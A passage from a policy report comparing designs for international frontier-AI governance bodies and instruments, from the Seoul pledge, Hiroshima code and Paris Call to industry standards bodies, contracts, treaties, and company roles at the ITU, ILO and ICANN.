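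Ho and colleagues would consider excluding states that are likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that accept a set of safety rules. This would reduce the danger, but it would also leave out people whose governments are hostile or refuse to sign. A collaborative could instead offer models somewhat behind the frontier. These would be good enough for many uses in schools and clinics, though the countries receiving them could fairly object that they were getting inferior models.

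Access alone may also achieve little, because a country can't do much with a model without electricity, trained people and local companies that can build on it. Ho and colleagues doubt that a collaborative would necessarily be a better use of development money than the alternatives. That doubt is more serious than the security risk for a body whose only aim is to help poor countries.

### Getting states to accept standards

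A governance organisation could monitor compliance more or less intrusively. Governments could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could also review each country's rules and enforcement, as international bodies for aviation and money laundering do, or it could send inspectors into large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

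All of these versions depend on states accepting the standards. Some will do so out of self-interest. Many countries follow the rules of the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, without being full members. A country with no frontier developer might likewise adopt ready-made AI standards, since it would give up very little and wouldn't have to write its own. The United States and China have more to lose, and their agreement would have the most effect.

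Belfield would use access to chips to persuade reluctant countries to join. Developers need each new generation of chips to stay competitive, so a country can't avoid this pressure by stockpiling. Many of the steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies each, and the leading companies are in the United States and allied countries. A register of advanced chips could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

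This would put pressure on countries that import chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They might resent it, as some countries resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for dividing the world into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. China would gain a way to buy chips that it can't buy now because of American export controls. But Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of China's rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The plan also includes no way to pressure the United States, which would lead the group that controls the chip supply. The agency could end up with the most influence over countries that build no frontier models.

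Speed is another difficulty, because international standards usually take years to develop and a frontier model can be outdated within one. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could deal with urgent risks first. However, countries left out of the early decisions may be harder to recruit later.

Belfield's allied partnership would be more radical. In its later stages, chip makers could sell their best products preferentially, or exclusively, to the partnership, and private frontier projects would merge into it. Belfield ranks it against a purely private project and a national one on seven properties. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement. The programme that built the F-35 fighter jet, which Belfield considers the closest precedent, is notorious for delays and overspending.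 The US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting its allies. Most of the world would have no part in them, so the partnership is a poor choice for a body meant to represent all countries.

### Who would lead, and whether China would join

Chesterman and Hall suggest that a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and "responsible companies" could start the agency without waiting for every country to agree, and let others join later. They name the UK, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as possible founders. The United States and China will be indispensable in the long run, they write, but should not be able to block the process at the start. The agency would give a permanent home to the work of the safety institutes' network (now called the International Network for Advanced AI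 Measurement, Evaluation and Science), but would not license every model.

These founders could agree on how to test models, and some already have institutes that do it, but they lack authority over developers. Apart from Britain's partial claim to Google DeepMind, they are home to few frontier companies. The agency would get access to the strongest models only if developers volunteered, or if its members made testing a condition of selling to their citizens. A coalition that includes large markets could try imposing that condition, but Chesterman and Hall don't say whether it should.

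OpenAI's proposal has the opposite strength, because it starts with the government that has the most power over American developers. Lehane suggested connecting the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with safety institutes abroad, and compared the result to the IAEA, which includes China. In early July, Altman developed the idea into a forum that would include governments and independent experts, set standards, and supply technology to countries and companies that "follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also wanted it to restrain the commercial pressures that push developers into unsafe races. OpenAI sells the technology that the forum would supply, so the company would gain customers as more members joined.

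China's place in the plan soon became less clear. Two weeks after Altman's article, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) described an international framework based on American law and democratic values, without mentioning China. By September, OpenAI wanted a US-led coalition, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had meanwhile proposed a US-led standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* pointed out that China has little reason to heed an American standards body.

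China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization of its own. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue for a UN-centred system in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which includes contributions from staff at Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the US and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in September 2026 even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. But Trump and Xi's summit that month produced no agreement on AI safety. Prescott (2026) writes in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that this failure may prove a "fatal blunder". If each country ends up leading its own organisation, neither organisation will be able to assure its members about the other country's developers.

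An American-led body could still do useful work on American models, provided the companies don't write their own rules. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 accept the standards plan AI executives presented to it in June, but add government and civil society to the process and make the results enforceable. The White House is the larger obstacle. Bloomberg reported in May that it was unclear whether the administration would welcome guidelines that included China, and Trump's speech to the UN in September makes that look less likely.

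### The case against a new body

Some researchers doubt that the world needs a new organisation. Hausenloy and Dennis examined four popular models in 2023 and concluded that nobody could simply "copy-paste" any of them. The IAEA deals with states, but companies build frontier AI, and opaque models are hard to verify. The UN's aviation agency rests on a treaty, and governments would struggle to agree on a similar one today. CERN does research and doesn't regulate. The IPCC can't enforce anything, and its reports may take too long to keep up with AI. Hausenloy and Dennis thought it was too early to launch an AI organisation and advised the UN to build norms and consensus while its technical capacity grew.

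Huw Roberts has objected to an IPCC for AI. As Maas and Villalobos report his argument, the IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and AI has had no such preparation. In a 2024 article in *International Affairs*, Roberts and three co-authors extended the objection to any central AI body. They argued that rivalry between states and the poor functioning of international institutions would hinder it, and that governments should strengthen existing bodies instead. Maas and Villalobos, who are more sympathetic to new institutions, concede that states increasingly prefer to adapt old ones, and that the United States has moved away from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

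Others fear an agency would do too much. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, an American group that favours limited government, has warned against a broad agency for AI. Billions of people use AI, so a body responsible for all of it could claim a say in almost anything. Ho and colleagues would limit their proposed body to advanced systems that pose significant global risks. They admit that it is hard to define which systems qualify, because the frontier keeps moving. A narrow mandate with a threshold that experts revise every year would answer much of the concern about overreach.

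Belfield answers three criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. One is that states don't agree on the danger. Belfield replies that the leading states already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing will supply better evidence. The Security Council's meeting in September 2026 suggests that concern has spread since Belfield wrote, though concerned states may still not consent to a body like the IAEA.

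Some critics say that inspectors can't count software as they count uranium. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. By 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. This is a good answer for training, but it doesn't help once someone has copied a finished model. Belfield also grants that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or the ability to split training across many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary. Finally, Belfield rejects the criticism that the IAEA has failed, because most assessments judge it a success.

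The warning against copying is right, but it applies mostly to slogans such as "an IAEA for AI". Hausenloy and Dennis recommend combining parts of several institutional models, and most people who want an agency are in effect recommending the same. Hausenloy and Dennis's advice to build norms first looks weaker after three years in which most of the ability to test AI models has developed in national institutes, outside the UN's control. Strengthening existing bodies is faster than founding a new one, since they already have members and staff. But the OECD or the ITU would have to persuade developers to give it access to their models, just as a new agency would.

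Chesterman and Hall reply to the sceptics that waiting has drawbacks too, because governments that wait for a disaster will have to build the institution in the middle of one. This argument justifies starting now but doesn't settle which body to create.

### Matching the design to the goal

A founder should choose the body that asks the least of developers and governments while still being able to reach the goal.

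| Goal | Suitable design | Can it start without a new treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| A shared account of the risks | Scientific commission | Yes; the Scientific Panel already exists |
| Common tests and incident reports | Network of safety institutes with a permanent secretariat | Yes, through agreements between institutes |
| Better safety methods | Joint safety project | Yes, through contracts with developers and money from willing governments |
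| Wider access to AI | Collaborative | Yes, through purchase contracts |
| Emergency talks between states | An existing forum, such as the Security Council | Yes |
| Longer testing or a slower pace | Agency with monitoring powers, backed by national penalties | Only partly; matching national laws could come first, but rights to inspect in several countries would probably need a treaty |

The network of safety institutes is the most practical place to begin. Belfield, Lehane, and Chesterman and Hall disagree about who should lead an international body, but all three proposals would build on these institutes. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also supports a network of national institutions that would agree on shared methods. The institutes already have technical staff and some access to models, and developers want common tests. A small secretariat could keep the methods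 up to date and admit newly created institutes. If governments later wanted an agency, it would already have working procedures and people who know how to use them.

The bodies also differ in how well they would work if one leading developer refused to take part. A scientific commission would have a gap in its evidence but could still publish, and a collaborative could buy from another developer. An agency meant to slow frontier development could fail altogether, because the developer outside it would gain from everyone else's restraint. Its founders would need the support of the American and Chinese governments before asking any company to slow down, while the other bodies could start with whoever was willing.

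## Choosing between pledges, codes, contracts and treaties

Every governance body described so far would need written promises from someone. If a network of safety institutes wants to test a model before release, the developer could announce that it will cooperate, sign a contract, or obey a national law that requires the test. Anyone drafting or judging such a promise should be able to say whom it binds, what exactly they have promised, how outsiders would learn of a breach, and what the consequences would be.

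This section covers the instruments roughly from weakest to strongest. A treaty binds states more firmly than a contract does, but it reaches companies only through national law, so a detailed contract may well affect a developer more than a vague treaty.

### The Seoul pledge of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and the UK hosted in Seoul, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as Zhipu AI from China and companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

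Each company promised to assess the risks of its models before and during training and before release. It would decide which severe risks it considered intolerable, set thresholds for them, and explain how it would stay below those thresholds. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model. It would also publish a safety framework setting all this out before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

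The pledge has no penalties. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to tell whether the company has crossed a threshold, because each company chose its own thresholds and ran most of the tests.

Governments were supposed to fill part of this gap. TVC News reported that governments and companies had agreed to use the Paris summit to define red lines, or levels of risk that would require international action. The summit produced none. Its final statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, only "notes" the voluntary commitments from Seoul and the earlier Bletchley Park summit. The companies' safety frameworks were presented in hotels around the city, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. The United States and the UK refused to sign the statement. The American delegation objected to its references to existential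 risk and to a role for the UN, according to EPC's *The Paris Summit*, while the British government thought it had too little substance on global governance and national security.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what can happen when someone accuses a developer of breaking a pledge. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google said it was keeping its commitments. No official body had the job of deciding who was right, so the dispute ended without a ruling.

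### Scoring companies on what they promised

No official body checks whether AI companies keep their voluntary pledges, but researchers have tried to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that the Biden administration had obtained from them, starting in July 2023. Its detailed rubric gave credit only for conduct the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

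Those zeros are better evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promises than that eleven companies leave their weights unprotected. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves, and under this method it would get the same score as a company with no security. Promises that outsiders can't check are still a problem, because they do nothing to reassure competitors.

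A second study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), examined the results of the Seoul commitments. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, and the study graded all of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Almost no framework included a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a capability threshold at which the company would pause development.

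These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. The criteria also go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul. But the companies did promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the study found these vague or missing in most frameworks. Because the companies wrote their own frameworks, they could keep the promise to publish one without accepting a limit that might disadvantage them.

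Drafters can make a pledge easier to check by including the evidence that will show whether it has been kept. If a developer says only "We will protect our weights," outsiders can't tell whether it has done so. If it adds "An outside auditor will test our protection every year, and we will publish the auditor's conclusion," they can look for the published conclusion each year, and the developer doesn't have to reveal secrets that would help thieves.

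### The Hiroshima code and its public reports

A code of conduct is usually more detailed than a pledge, and may come with a procedure for showing how companies apply it. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, drew up such a code for developers of advanced AI through a process that Japan started in Hiroshima. The code's eleven actions include testing models before release, reporting their limitations, securing their weights and sharing information about incidents. In March 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to help monitor the code, according to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024).

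The OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025. Participating organisations answer a long, seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, who inside the organisation is responsible for them, how they handle incidents, and how they label AI-generated content. The OECD then publishes the answers. The first round, in April 2025, had 20 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, but Meta and xAI did not. The other participants included several large Japanese companies and some small firms that build no frontier models.

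The common questionnaire is the framework's main advantage over the Seoul commitments. MLex reported from the Paris summit that speakers, including one from the Canadian AI company Cohere, said voluntary commitments had produced patchy results and that their growing number complicated matters for developers. The Hiroshima process was at least standardising the questions. If two companies answer the same question about outside testing, a reader can compare their answers and spot an evasive one.

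The answers are still self-reported, and the OECD doesn't inspect companies to confirm them, so it would probably miss a false report unless an employee or a journalist exposed it. A company that stops reporting loses only some goodwill. The total number of reports is also a misleading measure of success because it includes small firms. Reports from every frontier developer would be more useful than ten times as many reports with three of those developers missing.

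A UN body could use the OECD's reporting framework without new powers. It could ask the OECD to add questions that matter to non-member countries, such as how well a model's safeguards work in Swahili or Bengali. It could also publish a list of frontier developers that haven't answered.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted heads of government and AI executives, many of them by video, and collected signatures for a new declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the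 UK had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed. The Call remains open to others.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions but that the United States did not sign. Google, Meta and China did not sign either. The Paris Call therefore covers fewer frontier developers than the Seoul pledge but, unlike that pledge, applies the same text to governments and companies.

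The strength of each promise depends on its verb and its conditions:

| Subject | What the signatories undertake |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers commit to mechanisms for stopping models they control, including during training and internal use |
| Disclosure | Developers commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Independent evaluation | Developers commit to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice |
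| Removal of safeguards from open-weight models | Developers acknowledge the risk |
| Test results | All agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository |
| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to offer secure and confidential channels |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments recognise that laws need to make responsibilities clear |
| Incidents | All commit to share information, and see value in exploring whether a new mechanism would help |

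The shutdown promise improves on many earlier texts because it covers models that a company uses only internally, where the public would never see a problem. But outsiders can't check it unless the developer demonstrates the shutdown mechanism to someone. The condition on independent evaluation is worse, because a company that lets almost no outsiders test its models could argue that this is its existing practice.

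The promise to publish test results in a repository would be the easiest to check, since the repository either exists or doesn't. But the text doesn't specify who would run it, when it would open, or who would decide which findings are too sensitive to publish.

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks enforcement power, and also notes that it has no shared limits on risk. CeSIA is right about enforcement, because the Call has no secretariat to receive complaints and no penalty for ignoring the text. Its list of urgent priorities also differs slightly between versions. "Verification" appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch version, but not in the Canadian one.

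The signatories' promise of strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" could become more useful. It adds little where the law already requires compliance, and nothing where a country has no standards. But governments could recognise a standard that somebody else wrote. If the network of safety institutes agreed on a minimum test for models that might help build biological weapons, and the nine governments recognised it, the companies that signed would have promised to follow it. A global body looking for a quick result could start by drafting such a test.

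### The companies' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write standards themselves, through a body they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a US-led standards body. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire excellent engineers and pay for large amounts of computing power (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

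Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on such a regulator, but they did not. The White House drafted an executive order for a body with federal oversight, but the draft failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*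 (李, 2026). At the end of September the companies hoped to launch the Authority, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The Authority's planned work covers most of what earlier pledges left vague. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and define what the companies' earlier voluntary commitments require in practice. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some tests, but some members doubt that the Center has enough resources as tests become more complex.

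FINRA can discipline brokers mainly because the law supports its authority. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop serving the public.

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
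|---|---|---|
| Private organisation with industry money | Yes | Yes, in Hassabis's proposal |
| Law requires companies to join | Yes, for nearly all brokers who serve the public | No; the companies had not settled the terms of membership |
| Public regulator approves the rules | Yes, the SEC approves most of them | No |
| Who decides which companies the rules cover | Congress and the SEC | The Authority, through its own capability thresholds |
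| Checks on members | FINRA examines firms and can demand records | Outside tests and certified auditors; its own testing undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |

The plan has FINRA's private form and funding sources but lacks its compulsory membership and public approval. Because membership is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a ruling can resign, perhaps a week before launching the model the ruling covers. Expulsion would do some harm to its reputation, though customers might care more if insurers or large buyers began to require membership.

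Approval by a public authority also protects members from competition law. American courts have often accepted rules that brokers make together, because the SEC supervises them. If AI companies agreed privately to delay their releases, a prosecutor or an excluded rival could call it collusion. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez says the dispute is about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere signed the Paris Call, which suggests that rules as such are not its main objection.

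The next dispute will probably be over the capability thresholds. 李 reports that the Authority's first evaluations are not expected to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, though the standards could apply to their models later if those models become capable enough. Leaving them out makes sense if the thresholds track danger, but the three companies setting the thresholds would be competing with everyone below them. Those companies had already founded an industry body with Microsoft, the Frontier Model Forum. Someone who had worked with it also doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one mainly to answer public concern.

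Still, a global body should not ignore the Authority if it opens. The Authority could write detailed rules much faster than diplomats can, and its members know where models fail. Safety institutes could adopt its definition of an incident or accept its certified auditors, provided it publishes the standards and lets outsiders test them. They should not treat membership as proof that a model is safe until a public body can reject the Authority's rules or punish its members.

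### Contracts

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, but a court or arbitrator can enforce it. It is therefore the strongest promise a global body can get from a company without involving a legislature. Vaccine makers, for example, have signed contracts promising the World Health Organization part of their output in a future flu pandemic.

Suppose a UN agency pays $50 million a year for access to a model for clinics in 30 countries. The contract could require the developer to deliver the results of named safety tests at least two weeks before it switches the clinics to a new version. If the results are late, the agency could keep the old version and withhold $5 million, a tenth of the yearly fee. The agency would know about the breach on the day the deadline was missed.

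That is far more exact than anything in the Seoul pledge or the Paris Call. But $5 million means little to a company that spends billions on computing power. An agency can demand only about as much as its business is worth to the developer, unless several large buyers put the same clause in their contracts. Governments buy a lot of software, so a standard clause for public purchases might influence developers more than another declaration would.

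UN organisations generally have immunity from national courts, so their contracts usually send disputes to arbitration. A 1958 treaty makes arbitration awards enforceable in more than 170 countries. Because the proceedings are often confidential, a body that wants the public to know about breaches has to write publication into the contract. The developer's home state can still forbid delivery, for instance through export controls, so the contract should also require the developer to give notice and a refund if that happens.

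### The EU's code, with a law behind it

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers general-purpose AI models in the EU. The EU's Code of Practice for these models describes one way to meet those duties, and companies can choose whether to sign it. A company that signs can point to the Code to show that it complies, but one that doesn't has to convince the European Commission some other way.

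Independent experts led the drafting of the code, with comments from nearly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, whereas under a purely voluntary scheme its refusal would have left it with no obligations.

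The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. A signatory must write a framework for managing severe risks and give it to the Commission's AI Office. It must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and hold back any model that exceeds that level. Before putting a model on the European market, it must report to the AI Office on the risks it found and the safeguards it chose. It must also let independent evaluators test the model unless an exception applies, for example if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

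Much of this resembles the Seoul pledge, but here a regulator receives the documents, can ask for more and, since August 2026, can fine a company that breaks the Act. The public sees less, because companies may publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, with sensitive parts removed. A government outside the EU may therefore benefit from safer models without learning much about how the Commission judged them.

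Other governments could copy the Code more easily than they could write their own, but many would struggle to enforce it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The assessment may miss unpublished work, and the 24 countries do not represent the whole world. Countries with fewer resources are probably even less prepared. The study recommends coordinating verification across borders so that others can check, compare and track safety commitments over time. A small country could then rely on a larger country's inspectors, if it trusted them.

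### Treaties

A treaty binds the states that ratify it and can require them to pass similar laws, admit inspectors, or refuse to trade with states that don't join. It is also more likely than a pledge to survive a change of government. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons give international inspectors the right to inspect private plants, and no pledge or company contract has secured such access on a comparable scale.

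States have no treaty specifically on frontier AI. The closest thing is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 after about two years of work. It requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, each state may either apply the Convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures". This flexibility helped make it possible for both the United States and the EU to sign. It also means that developers can't tell from the Convention what they must do before releasing a model.

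According to Microsoft's study of older institutions, treaties had better prospects when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization near the end of the Second World War, and states now rely more on overlapping formal and informal arrangements. Microsoft has an interest in this conclusion because it recommends basing national regulation and international governance on standards that industry helps to write. But the conclusion also fits the politics of 2026, when the United States opposes global regulation.

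Treaties can be slow to change even after states ratify them. A treaty that fixed a threshold of computing power in its main text might be out of date before it took effect. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can vote to tighten agreed cuts without each parliament having to ratify the change. An AI treaty could similarly put its tests and thresholds in an annex and let members revise them every year on expert advice. States would then be accepting duties they can't fully predict, so they might demand a right to opt out.

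### What speaks for each

| Instrument | Speed | Breadth | Precision | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Can take a single summit | Any willing company or state, including rivals | Usually low | Reputation only |
| Code with public reports | 18 months from the Hiroshima code to the first reports | Any willing organisation | Moderate, thanks to common questions | Reputation, with easier comparison |
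| Industry standards body | About half a year from proposal to planned launch | Its members | Could be high | Weak unless law requires membership |
| Contract | Weeks or months | Only the parties | High | Arbitration, within the value of the deal |
| Code backed by law | Ten months for the EU's Code, after more than three years for the Act | Every company in that market | High | Fines and other orders |
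| Treaty | Usually years | Every state that ratifies, and companies through national law | As much as states will accept | Depends on national law, inspection and trade measures |

The choice of instrument should depend on how much a developer would gain by breaking its word. A developer would gain almost nothing by abandoning a shared definition of an incident, so a pledge or a common questionnaire is enough. Skipping two extra months of testing could win it a large part of the market, so a pledge to do that testing will hold only as long as every leading developer happens to keep it. A global body that can't get a law passed should still ask for the testing pledge, but it shouldn't report the signatures as a success.

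Weak instruments can also lead to stronger ones. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became legal duties within two years, first in the EU and then in California. Legislators could require these frameworks because companies had already shown they could write them. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to do something similar on a larger scale by assembling a common safety baseline from the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and other existing texts. Such a baseline would be most useful if every item stated a duty, the evidence of compliance, and who receives that evidence. A government could then copy an item into its law, and an agency could copy it into its next contract.

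## Giving companies a voice without giving them the decision

Governments will copy a safety baseline into law only if it is technically sound, and many of the people who can judge its soundness are employed by the companies it would restrict. A global body that shuts these people out may write tests that don't work, but if it gives them too much influence, it risks *capture*, which means coming to serve the interests of the industry it is meant to oversee. Even without bribery, the staff of a small secretariat may come to see most questions as the companies do if the same few companies provide its information, its money and perhaps its employees' next jobs.

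### Five roles a company can have

| Role | What the company gains | Main risk for the body |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | A chance to put its evidence and arguments on record | It chooses which facts to tell |
| Consulted party | An early look at drafts, and time to object | Officials start writing drafts they expect companies to accept |
| Expert member | An employee, serving as an individual, helps write the findings | The employee may protect the employer, even without meaning to |
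| Funder | Goodwill, contact with officials, and influence over which projects go ahead | Officials avoid offending a donor they need |
| Voting member | A share in the decision, and sometimes the power to block it | Companies help decide their own duties |

Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council as witnesses in September 2026. Microsoft was the top sponsor of the ITU's AI for Good summit in 2025, its president sits on a commission the ITU set up in 2026, and one of its researchers is on the Scientific Panel. Each of these roles looks modest on its own, so anyone judging a company's influence should consider its roles across related bodies together.

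### Companies as paying members of the ITU

The ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). A company can join one of its three branches (radio, standards or development) as a Sector Member. Full membership of the standards branch normally costs at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year, with cheaper options for small firms and universities. The company's engineers can then propose standards, help draft them and chair the drafting groups. A company that chooses to pay more gets no extra rights.

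Only states vote on ITU treaties, such as the one that divides up radio frequencies. A purely technical standard passes if nobody raises a substantive objection during a four-week comment period. If a dispute remains, the drafting group can still approve the standard unless two or more governments at its meeting object. For a standard that affects policy or regulation, the ITU consults all member states, and a single government at the meeting can block it.

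This arrangement has produced standards that companies use, such as H.264, a video format that the ITU developed with two other standards organisations and that became the most common format for online video. The main criticism is that whoever sends the most engineers has the most influence. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition, which many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia would probably adopt as policy. Few human rights groups have the money or staff to follow such work.

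Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the effort to turn an ITU standard for comparing AI models, adopted in March 2025, into a working test system. Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while their Chinese counterparts have planned and organised. American developers could correct much of this imbalance by sending people to the ITU, but some small countries can't afford to send anyone.

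### Employers and workers at the ILO

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives private groups votes. Each member state sends four delegates to its annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' organisations and unions. All four vote as individuals, so a workers' delegate can vote against the government that nominated her.

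A new labour treaty needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments have half the votes, and employers and workers have a quarter each. Governments and workers together can therefore pass a treaty that every employer opposes. To block it, employers would have to win over slightly more than a sixth of the government delegates. The treaty then binds only the countries whose parliaments ratify it.

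The ILO has adopted more than 190 treaties this way, and by 2020 all its member states had ratified the one against the worst forms of child labour. But employers have sometimes obstructed its work. In 2012 they disputed whether an ILO treaty of 1948 protects the right to strike, and the conference committee that reviews countries' conduct could not agree on which cases to examine that year. The dispute was still unresolved in 2023, when the ILO's governing body referred it to the International Court of Justice. Critics point out that more than half the world's workers have informal jobs, such as street selling, and that unions and employers' organisations represent them poorly.

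Copying the ILO for AI would be difficult because the companies would have no organised opponent. Unions have members, elected leaders and a long record of bargaining with employers, but no comparable group speaks for the people who use AI or lose work to it. The ILO's employer delegates also represent thousands of firms, whereas perhaps half a dozen frontier developers would each be voting on their own duties.

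### Shared control at ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) goes further and gives governments a mostly advisory role. This California nonprofit, founded in 1998, coordinates the top level of internet names, such as .com and .org. Its board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee drawn from ICANN's communities picks eight. Groups responsible for internet addresses, national domains and general domains choose two each, individual internet users choose one, and the chief executive has the last seat. Companies that sell domain names share the general-domains group with other businesses and non-commercial users.

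At ICANN, governments have their own committee but no vote on the board. When they agree on advice, the board can reject it only if 60 percent of directors vote to do so. The US government supervised ICANN's central technical functions under a contract until 2016, when it handed oversight to ICANN's own communities.

The naming system has kept working through enormous growth, and ICANN can enforce its contracts because a company can't run a top-level domain without access to the central list. But critics have long objected that ICANN gets most of its money from domain-name industry fees and sometimes favours companies over governments. Amazon applied for the .amazon domain in 2012, and countries in the Amazon region objected. ICANN rejected the application on governments' advice, but an independent review panel found in 2017 that the board had failed to examine the governments' reasons independently.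 In 2019 the board let Amazon's application proceed.

The fight over .org also shows how much ICANN still depends on its home state. In 2019 a private equity firm agreed to buy the organisation that runs .org, a domain many charities use. ICANN refused consent in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general had urged it to do so.

No global AI body controls anything that developers need as much as a domain company needs ICANN's list. If developers ran the board of such a body, it would have little leverage over a member that ignored its decisions. The ITU's division of labour suits AI better, because companies could help write test methods while governments decided which models must pass them. The ozone treaty's panels of industry experts followed much the same principle.

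### The AI for Good Global Commission

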